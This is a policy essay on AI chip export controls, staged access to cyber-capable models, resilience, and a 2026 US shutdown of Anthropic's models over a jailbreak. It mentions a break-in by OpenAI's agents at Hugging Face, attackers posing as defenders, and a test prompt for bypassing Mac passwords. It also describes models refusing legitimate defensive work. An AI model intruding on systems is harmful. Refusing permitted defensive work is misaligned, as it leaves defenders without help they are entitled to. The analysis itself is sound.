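A large training run needs many connected chips for months, so a shortage of chips delays it. A developer with a fifth of its rival's chips would need about 15 months for a run that takes the rival three months. But the delay ends once the model is finished, and better algorithms can shorten it.

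A country needs chips for as long as it uses AI at scale. If each chip can run 20 copies of an AI agent that writes software or analyses intelligence, a country with one million chips can run 20 million copies at once, and a country with 100,000 can run two million. More efficient software helps both countries and leaves the ten-to-one ratio unchanged. Export controls could therefore preserve a large military or economic advantage even if the two countries' models were equally good.

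However, this second aim calls for somewhat different rules. Running a model doesn't require all the chips to be in one place, so small rentals and scattered smuggled chips are nearly as useful as a single large data centre. A chip's memory also matters more for running models than for training them. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which make it harder for Chinese companies to build chips for either purpose.

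Chip controls are least effective at keeping AI from criminals. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) describes keeping advanced AI from malicious actors as one purpose of the Diffusion Rule. But a criminal can download a frontier model instead of training one. Kimi K3 would fit on about 35 chips the size of an H100, which together have less than 5% of the computing power that the November rule allows a restricted company to rent. The limit does not apply if the criminal works through a company in a country outside the embargoed group.

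The controls might still help indirectly. If they delay a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, criminals get the model later and defenders have longer to prepare. The delay would last only as long as the controls held back the most capable developer willing to publish.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

The main objection to chip controls is that they may undermine themselves over time. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that the controls give the Chinese market to rivals such as Huawei, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. Huawei can spend the extra revenue on better chips, and Chinese programmers will learn to write software for them instead of for Nvidia's. China might then no longer need American chips and could sell its own to other countries, so the United States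 would have less revenue and could no longer put pressure on China by withholding chips. President Trump has supported this argument.

Supporters of the controls reply that China's chip industry lacks manufacturing capacity rather than customers. If Huawei can already sell every chip its suppliers can make, Nvidia's absence from China does not let it make more. On this view, the controls that most affect China's self-sufficiency are those on chipmaking tools and memory, which the United States and some of its allies have tightened since 2022. *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) describes a bill, the Match Act, that would press the Netherlands and Japan to further restrict the sale and maintenance of chipmaking tools.

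China also began pursuing self-sufficiency long before the controls. In 2014 it set up a national fund to invest in chip companies. In 2025 its officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 even when American law allowed it. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that in August 2026 Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was close to zero, months after the United States began considering licences for the H200. By 18 November Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China despite US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

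Selling more chips would also add to China's computing power immediately. About 150,000 H200s would provide as much computing power as the most Kessler expected Huawei to produce in all of 2025. In return, the United States might reduce Huawei's revenue, but that would slow Chinese chipmaking only years later, if at all.

The reply is convincing for the next few years, but less so over a decade or more. Shortages give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own tools and a guaranteed market if they succeed. A temporary advantage could be worth that drawback if the most dangerous AI systems appear soon, but if they are fifteen years away, the United States may find that it used its influence too early. The objection would become much stronger if Chinese companies began to make advanced lithography machines, or if Huawei had more chips than its domestic customers wanted.

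## Staged access to models and the time it buys defenders

Chip controls affect who can build a powerful model. Once a company has built one, it must decide who may use it and how soon. Under staged access, vetted users get a new capability first, and everyone else gets it later or in a reduced form. The delay is meant to let defenders prepare before attackers have anything comparable, so its value depends on which defenders get early access and how long they need to prepare.

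### From GPT-2 to structured access

OpenAI tried an early form of staged release with GPT-2 in 2019. It published the smallest model, with 124 million parameters, in February and larger ones in May and August, watching for misuse before each step. In November it released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Before publishing the larger models, OpenAI shared them with selected research partners, who studied bias, misuse and ways to detect the model's output. OpenAI could have stopped at any stage, but could not have taken back the models it had already published. It also did not fully control the timing, because two graduate students trained and published their own replica of the full model in August, six months after OpenAI announced the original.

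OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private and served the model through an API. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane called this kind of arrangement "structured access". The developer runs the model and lets users interact with it without giving them a copy, so the developer can allow some uses and block others, and outsiders have trouble copying or altering the model. Bernardi and colleagues list staged release and API access among the ways to influence how a capability spreads. Today's programmes combine the two. A company keeps the model on its own computers, gives different people access to different versions, and admits more people over time.

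### How OpenAI sorts its users

Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity, relaxes a model's external filters separately from its trained refusals. The Blue tier removes the external filters from certain general-purpose models. The Red tier adds models that OpenAI has trained to do security work and to refuse less.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which introduced the two tiers in August, tests how often the models helped with advanced requests, such as getting past a login or linking several exploits. The table shows those results beside the access rules OpenAI had in force in November.

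| Level | Who can get it | What they get | Advanced requests completed in the August test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | General models with full safeguards | 1.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals from some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol | 2.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Red | Approved businesses | Fewer refusals from the newest general models, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber | 95.0% (GPT-5.6 Cyber) |
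| Red with separate approval | Some Red organisations | GPT-6 Cyber | Not yet released |

Blue makes almost no difference on this test, because the model still refuses when the filters are gone. But the test covers the kind of work that OpenAI reserves for Red, and does not measure how much Blue helps with the tasks it is meant for, such as analysing malicious software, reviewing code and checking patches.

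One of the test prompts shows why OpenAI looks at the user as well as the request. The prompt was a request for a program that gets around a Mac's password protection and decrypts the Chrome browser's stored cookies, which can keep a user logged in to websites. GPT-5.6 Cyber complied, but the models available at the lower levels refused. A security tester might need such a program to show a client what a thief could do with a stolen laptop, but a thief could ask for it in the same words.

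Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they want to do. OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, have a paid account, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key, so a stolen password is not enough to get in. Organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber through the API must send requests from network addresses OpenAI has approved. Customers may not resell their access or build it into a product for the public. Even after approval, the normal safeguards apply until someone switches to the reduced ones.

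Such conditions matter more as a programme grows. If each approved organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its account, there is about a 40% chance of at least one case a year among 50 organisations. With 2,000 organisations, the company should expect about 20 cases a year. Physical keys and approved networks reduce the chance for each organisation, but they do little against an employee who misuses his own access.

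OpenAI therefore monitors what approved users do. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI added more monitoring and more frequent check-ins between GPT-6 Cyber and the company when a request involves high-risk behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* also describes training the model to stay within the limits a researcher sets. After the Hugging Face incident, companies have reason to worry about the model's actions as well as the customer's intentions.

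Monitoring may expose unfixed flaws in defenders' systems to an outside company, but it also lets the company withdraw access. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts after finding that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Closing an account stops further help, but the user keeps any instructions or exploits the model has already provided.

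### Anthropic's narrower start

Anthropic began with far fewer users, giving Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations in April under its programme Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business, Cisco, Nvidia, the Linux Foundation, the bank JPMorganChase and security companies such as CrowdStrike. Most of them make or protect software that many other people use, so their fixes reach far beyond the group.

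Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also used the model. *OpenAI Daybreak Is Here*, from the newsletter exploringchatgpt, cites a TechCrunch report that Firefox shipped 423 bug fixes in April 2026, up from 31 in April 2025. Other tools and extra staff time may explain some of the increase, but it suggests that a capable software company can put early access to use within weeks.

In July, Anthropic's advanced public model, Claude Fable 5, passed cybersecurity questions to an older model, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Ordinary customers could still get an answer, but without the newest hacking ability. In October, Anthropic introduced three tiers that let security professionals apply for more access. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced at the end of September.

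Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak reflect different judgements about who should get a head start. Anthropic chose a small group whose work reaches almost everyone, and keeping the group small limits the number of accounts an attacker could steal. OpenAI takes applications, and The Vanguard USA reports that "thousands" of security professionals take part. A wider programme is riskier, but it can reach systems that only one hospital or factory uses and no large software company will examine.

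### Who gets left out

Large, established organisations find it easier to qualify. OpenAI considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, and a company that protects thousands of customers will look better on that measure than a small clinic that wants to protect itself. Individuals cannot apply for Red, although some have access as exceptions. This rule excludes many independent researchers, who find flaws in other people's software and report them, sometimes for a reward.

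A small organisation may still benefit through a supplier. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a scheme that lets approved partners build the models into security products and services for their own clients. A clinic with no security staff could hire such a partner, if it could afford the fee.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, an announcement of 3 September, also commits $1 billion over six months to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services in the United States and abroad. OpenAI has invited local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, charities and people who maintain open-source software to register. The United States alone has about 90,000 local governments, and if they shared the whole sum equally, each would get about $11,000. Much of it would come as access to OpenAI's own products,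 which can find a flaw, rather than as money that could pay a technician to visit a water plant.

In December OpenAI and Amazon added as much as $25 million in credits for essential services. Each eligible customer gets $50,000, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Unveils $25 Million AWS Credit Initiative*, so the money covers at most 500 customers. A $50,000 credit is about 4% of what OpenAI spent searching the Linux kernel, but it could still do a lot for a small organisation that has never had a thorough check.

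Foreign defenders backed by powerful governments have done fairly well. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency (ENISA), the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry among those with access. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. ENISA used the models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions rely on, and all four now have fixes. The list includes no country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Organisations there can apply in the ordinary way, but they have no similar agency to help them use the models. Any foreign user can also lose access if the US government intervenes, as it did in June.

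### Do the tiers weaken defenders?

The Vanguard USA reports that security researchers who complain that refusals leave them behind attackers point to the limits on Blue. Blue users get the same safeguards as the general public on GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models, so in effect they are also waiting for the newest capabilities.

In the best-known case, Hugging Face tried to use leading American models in July to analyse data from the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The models refused because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead. CBS News adds that Anthropic's models blocked attempts at reverse engineering because they misclassified the work as an attack. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and research fellow at King's College London, told CNA that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers have capable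 models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. He expects this disadvantage to grow as open models improve.

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia but not Anthropic, signed a letter that month making a related argument. They wrote that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and urged governments not to prohibit open weights.

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face case by admitting the company to its trusted access programme, a step it announced on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. In August it launched Blue and Red, and it says it is now working on reducing Astra's refusals for Blue users. But it also defends keeping limits, warning that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment". Attackers have already posed as defenders to get a model's help, as the group behind GTG-1002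 did with Anthropic's coding agent. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told CNA that the companies should keep safeguards but allocate capabilities more carefully than a single refusal policy allows.

The Hugging Face case shows a failure of preparation more than a flaw in vetting. Five days is quick for an application, but it is very slow during a break-in. Companies could avoid this delay by approving hospitals, utilities and important software suppliers in advance, with the extra capabilities switched off until they are needed.

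A defender whom OpenAI turns away can still download the same open-weight model as the attacker, as Hugging Face did. He then has the attacker's tools but not the head start that staged access was supposed to give him. He is worse equipped than the attacker only if he cannot run the open model, perhaps because he lacks the hardware or because his employer bans Chinese models, as the US Defense Department does. For reviewing code and checking patches, he may also do better with a newer American model with its safeguards on. The wider complaint is strongest from people who have to build exploits for legitimate reasons but don't work for a business that can get into Red.

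### The adaptation buffer

Staged access is meant to provide what Toner calls an "adaptation buffer", the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this period, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, putting the best models into widely used security software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological threats, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease and developing vaccines that work against many related viruses. She offers these only as examples, most of which do not require AI, and she isn't an expert in either field.

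There are two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay the moment when a capability becomes widely available, for example by keeping a new model closed for a while. Researchers can also predict a capability earlier, so that preparation starts before the model exists. A simple inequality shows how these fit together. Suppose that defenders get W months of warning before a capability appears, that attackers get it L months after it appears, and that defenders let S months pass after the warning before they start work. A defence that takes D months is ready in time if:

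W + L − S ≥ D

If attackers are five months behind and approval takes two months, a defender with no warning has three months to work. A year's warning would raise that to fifteen months.

Access programmes affect S as well as L. Anthropic opened its tiers to applications in October, six months after it announced Mythos Preview. By then GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview on one set of browser exploits, had been available for about two months. A researcher who had waited for Anthropic would have had no head start on that kind of attack, while the partners in Glasswing had about four months. The researcher could have gone to OpenAI sooner, since its three levels of access to GPT-5.5 were already in place in May (Corsummit, 2026).

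Toner acknowledges that the buffer may not always be long enough. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave defenders no time. Several new threats could arrive at once, or infrastructure operators might find it extremely hard to change how they work. She also thinks adaptation is much less promising against AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

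### Should resilience come first?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that governments should prioritise resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over restricting access. They call restriction brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience distributes defences across society. One technical advance that made models much cheaper to train could remove the chokepoint, and the damage would be greater if people had relied on it instead of strengthening other defences.

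Vetting, filters, monitoring and secure weights all protect one company's model, so if another developer publishes an equally capable one, they all stop limiting access to that capability at once. Suppose that such restrictions stop 95% of attacks and society has no other defences. If the restrictions fail, every attack gets through. If society instead has four independent defences, such as patching, staff training, network monitoring and backups, and each stops half of the attacks that reach it, about 6% get through. If one of the four fails completely, this rises to only 12.5%. In practice the defences would not be fully independent, because an organisation that patches slowly probably has poor backups too, but they are unlikely to all fail everywhere on the same day.

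Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that restriction could erode freedom. Governments that rely on it may need more and more power to maintain it as models become cheaper. The United States once controlled exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The comparison is imperfect because encryption mainly protects its users, while a model that writes exploits can help attackers or defenders. But it shows that a restriction meant to stop criminals can also hold back a technology that defenders need.

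This objection applies less to a company that voluntarily delays its own product. Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, and accept that limiting access might help in the short run. A different weakness of voluntary programmes is that a private company decides who counts as a defender, and an applicant it rejects may have no independent body to appeal to.

Bernardi and colleagues describe more precisely what society could do with the time. They divide adaptation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them when they happen, and remedying the damage afterwards. For attacks on critical infrastructure, countries could deter some attackers by agreeing to help one another with prosecutions. Operators could share information about attacks and use AI to detect intruders. They could also keep spare equipment and plan rapid repairs, while governments arrange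 compensation.

Remedies are useful when there is no time to remove a weakness. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers restored it within hours, without first repairing the compromised software, by operating switches at the substations by hand. This required switches that worked by hand and people who knew how to use them.

### The reply that resilience is slow

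Critics of the resilience argument can reply that governments have known for decades about weak computer security and poor preparation for pandemics without fixing either. Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of local organisations to act. Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this criticism, writing that the US federal government is not known for doing such things well and that its record on resilience so far has been underwhelming. Restricting a few AI companies is much simpler to organise than building resilience.

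They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. That is good advice, but it does not protect a hospital that is still running old software next year. Preparing for a risk also tends to get less money than reducing it at the source, even when governments accept that they need both. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of spending on climate change goes to adaptation.

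Work on securing open-source software can slow down even with money and good tools. OpenAI's project with the security company Trail of Bits aims to get issues in this software fixed. AI and human experts have examined 65 codebases, identified 1,885 issues and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 458, according to OpenAI. The number of accepted patches is about a quarter of the number of issues, though some issues may be duplicates or too minor to fix, and one patch may resolve several.

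Even if restriction gains a few months at most, as Kapoor and Narayanan think, defenders get those months each time companies hold back a new capability. A software company with early access could stay one generation ahead of attackers for years, as long as open models continued to lag. Organisations that need longer than the lag would not catch up, however many times companies repeated the delay.

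### Comparing the delay with the work

AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind in cyber skills, which gives a rough value for L. This value will not fit every attacker, since a criminal with a stolen account may get a capability sooner and a state that trains its own models does not depend on open releases. To protect against attackers who do depend on them, defenders need to know which defences they can complete within four to seven months.

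Browser makers can usually patch flaws in time. Mozilla releases a new version of Firefox about every four weeks and can send out an urgent fix within days. For flaws that take longer, one benchmark is the disclosure policy of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. It normally gives a software maker 90 days to produce a patch, then waits another 30 days for users to install it before publishing the details. The total is about four months, slightly less than the shortest lag. Mozilla's surge of fixes in April suggests that well-staffed companies can also handle many flaws at once.

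Industrial equipment takes much longer to patch, because many plants can install patches only during maintenance shutdowns. If each plant shuts down once a year and the dates are evenly spread, a third of them will have a shutdown within four months and 58% within seven. The others will still be running vulnerable software when attackers catch up. Some flaws can be fixed only by replacing the equipment, which NIST's guide to securing industrial systems says typically lasts 10 to 15 years. At the normal rate, operators would replace between 2% and 6% of their equipment during a lag of four to seven months.

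| Defence | Time needed | How much fits into a lag of 4 to 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a browser that updates itself | Days to about 4 months | Nearly all of it |
| Patching plants that shut down once a year | Up to 12 months | 33% to 58% of plants |
| Replacing industrial control equipment at the normal rate | 10 to 15 years | 2% to 6% of equipment |
| Phasing in the US rules on DNA screening | About 11 months | Only part of the process |
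| Getting a vaccine authorised as fast as for COVID-19 | Almost 11 months after scientists published the genome | Design and early trials |

New models also arrive before slow defenders have fixed the flaws revealed by the last one. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. ETV Bharat's *సైబర్ భద్రతకు OpenAI కొత్త అస్త్రం* (2026) reports that the company announced GPT-6.2 Cyber on 2 December and will again give eligible customers early access. A plant that needs twelve months to remove a flaw, for example, is exposed for seven months if attackers find the flaw after five. If new models keep revealing flaws every few months, another period of exposure begins before the previous one ends, so the plant is always vulnerable.

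Operators in this position can make better use of a short delay by choosing defences that work regardless of which flaw an attacker exploits. They can disconnect equipment that doesn't need to be online, keep backups where an intruder cannot reach them, and practise running the plant by hand. A well-run utility could do much of this in a few months. These measures would not stop every attack, but they could make a blackout much shorter.

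Biological defences need much more time, so early warning matters most there. In February 2025, OpenAI published its assessment that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Toner cited this assessment later that year and argued that the buffer for this capability had begun. The US government issued its policy on DNA screening in November 2026, and the last requirements take effect 340 days later, around October 2027. That is about 32 months after OpenAI's warning. If the government had started at once and needed only the same 340 days, it could have finished by early 2026.

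OpenAI's warning may have come before the danger. The mid-2025 laboratory trial did not show that AI helped novices with the complete task, and no similar trial of 2026 models has reported results. An early warning is useful even if it overestimates the immediate threat, provided that the defences would be worth having anyway. DNA screening and stocks of protective equipment would be, because both also help against attackers who don't use AI, and the equipment helps against natural outbreaks too.

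A delay of four to seven months is therefore long enough to fix flaws in widely used software, if its maintainers get access at the start. It only partly protects organisations that patch slowly, and how much they gain depends on how quickly they can limit the damage from an attack. It is too short to replace industrial equipment or build most biological defences from scratch.

This supports a longer delay for dangerous biological capabilities than for hacking. A closed provider can refuse help with pathogens indefinitely with little effect on most of its customers, but it cannot withhold advanced programming help for long without losing much of its business. Open release is the weak point in this approach. Toner considers her own position close to delaying the open release of new capabilities by a year or two. That would be long enough to phase in DNA screening and stockpile masks and respirators,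 but probably not to take a new kind of vaccine through all its trials. A company that delays its own open releases also cannot make its competitors do the same.

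## Government control over who may use a model

Staged access is voluntary, so a company can release a model that its government considers too dangerous. In June 2026 the US government used export-control law to overrule such a release for the first time. It barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and in response Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

### From voluntary review to a shutdown

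On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models qualified. A developer could then give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

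The length of the review matters to defenders because even trusted partners have to wait for it to end. If open-weight models would normally match a new model four to seven months after its release, and their developers keep working during the review, a 30-day review would use up 14% to 25% of the defenders' head start. A 90-day review would use up 43% to 75%.

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. It also leaves government departments' other legal powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

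On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a few partners in Project Glasswing could use it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public version.

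Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person". That term covers roughly everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

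Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so that evening it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed online.

Two weeks later Lutnick partly relented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, dated 26 June, which let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. The letter also exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed blocked despite having stronger safeguards. The difference makes some sense, because officials could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

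On the same day, OpenAI said that only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, would get its new model GPT-5.6 Sol at first. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this at the government's request. The company said it did not want this process to "become the long-term default", and by August ordinary customers could use the model. The government did not order OpenAI to limit access, but a company may find it hard to refuse a request two weeks after the government has shut down its main rival's best model. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that political appointees were deciding company by company who got new models, without any law or oversight.

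The Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter against the technique that had alarmed officials, and CAISI, the government's testing centre, had tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic also promised the government early access to important new models, prompt reports of serious weaknesses, and computing power for research. The executive order had not required anyone's approval, but Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

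### Was the shutdown justified?

The order followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that Amazon's chief executive took the findings to the Treasury Secretary, and that the order came after a 24-hour scramble.

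The government had a serious security case for acting quickly. Fable 5 had the hacking ability of Mythos 5, and only safeguards kept the public from using it. If those safeguards had a serious flaw, attackers could collect working exploits within hours, and nobody could take them back, whereas the government could restore access if the alarm proved false. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says that the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes his claim that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

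Anthropic's account is much less alarming. It says the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. When Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, they found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, which Anthropic's first statement did not mention. But every other model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also says CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

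If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept almost nothing from attackers. Its evidence comes from its own tests, which cover only the flaws in Amazon's report. The same technique might still have unlocked more dangerous help with harder targets, and independent tests on such targets would be better evidence. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that almost nobody in his field saw a factual basis for the order. In late July, Rasser still found the technical details unclear and could not tell whether any third party had confirmed them.

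Without published reasons, outsiders also cannot rule out other motives. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company sought limits on military use of its models. A federal judge struck down the label in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), but Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals panel sided with the Pentagon. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions another theory, that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company a powerful version of its model without the White House's permission.

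Even if the first decision was reasonable, it was only reasonable for a short time. A shutdown is worth its cost on a given day if:

p × H > C

Here p is the probability that the jailbreak is serious, H is the daily harm a serious jailbreak would do, and C is the daily cost of going without the model. Suppose H is $2 billion and C is $50 million. The shutdown is then worthwhile if p is above 2.5%, so officials can act on weak evidence. But if tests over the next few days show that weaker models do the same things, p may fall below 2.5%, in which case the shutdown should end. These figures are invented, and H in particular is very hard to estimate. The reasoning still supports emergency orders that expire unless officials produce better evidence, whereas Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice".

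The order also restricted access by nationality, which is a poor guide to who is dangerous. Under its terms, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could not have used it to repair the safeguards. This problem arose because officials were using a law designed for exports.

### Is a prompt and its reply an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal powers that Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department's export bureau, BIS, tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China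 and Russia.

Is-informed letters usually have a narrow target. BIS has often used them to stop American chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. The June letter covered every foreigner, although the section it cited concerns a short list of countries. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk and whether he had followed the public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

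It is also doubtful that a model's user receives an export. If an engineer in Toronto sends a question to a model on a server in Virginia, the reply reaches Canada but the weights stay on the server. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that cloud companies have relied on these opinions for years and that BIS still has them on its website.

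To restrict a Canadian engineer's use of a model in New York, the government must also rely on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A company may therefore need a licence to show a Russian employee in California the design of a controlled chip. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who uses Fable 5 receives nothing like a design, because he never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it.

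The government could reply that a rival can copy part of a model by collecting enough of its answers, a process called distillation, so access gradually gives the technology away. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An expert can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is less convincing if distillation is much easier than reconstructing source code. Even then, the risk would justify limits on customers who send millions of questions, but not a ban on a lawyer who sends ten.

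Under another theory, the model's replies are the technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which can include tools for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein thinks this definition arguably covers some replies. A working exploit might qualify, but a contract summary would not. The theory therefore supports controlling only certain replies, whereas Lutnick's letter restricted entire models.

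If the government's broad reading is correct, it would affect many companies other than AI developers. Mayer Brown warns that any company could need licences if it offers AI-based cloud services to foreigners or has foreign employees who maintain its systems.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion called the loss of Fable 5 "immediate, irreparable and existential".

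The 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging an agency in court, so a challenger generally has to show that the agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion argued that no existing law gave the Commerce Department this power. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise very important policies. That doctrine was central to the case in which the Supreme Court had struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in February.

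*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped its suit in early July, after the government withdrew the order. The case therefore left open whether the order was lawful, and the Commerce Department has not given up its claim to the power to issue such orders. The review that the White House described to companies in August is voluntary, so a developer could still receive a letter like the one Anthropic received, whether it declines the review or completes it.

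Congress could answer part of the question with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items already covered by the export rules. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule on rented chips in November. That rule mostly avoids the question by licensing the supply of chips, which are clearly goods.

Critics of the June order say that Congress would not need this bill if BIS already had the power. The bill is reasonable evidence of how legislators understood the law, although they sometimes legislate merely to remove doubt. Even if the bill passed, BIS would still have to establish that a model is an item covered by the export rules.

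### What defenders and allies lost

The shutdown took Mythos 5 away from the organisations that Anthropic had chosen to find and fix flaws in critical software, but it did not affect attackers who used open-weight models. PixelMind AI's *Disarming the Defenders*, a repost of a TechCrunch report, says that 76 security experts made a similar point in an open letter asking Lutnick to restore both models.

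The approved list of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. Foreign defenders waited longest, and Anthropic was still negotiating on behalf of its foreign partners four days later. The settlement also left ordinary users with a new filter that stops more harmless requests during routine programming, though Anthropic says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time.

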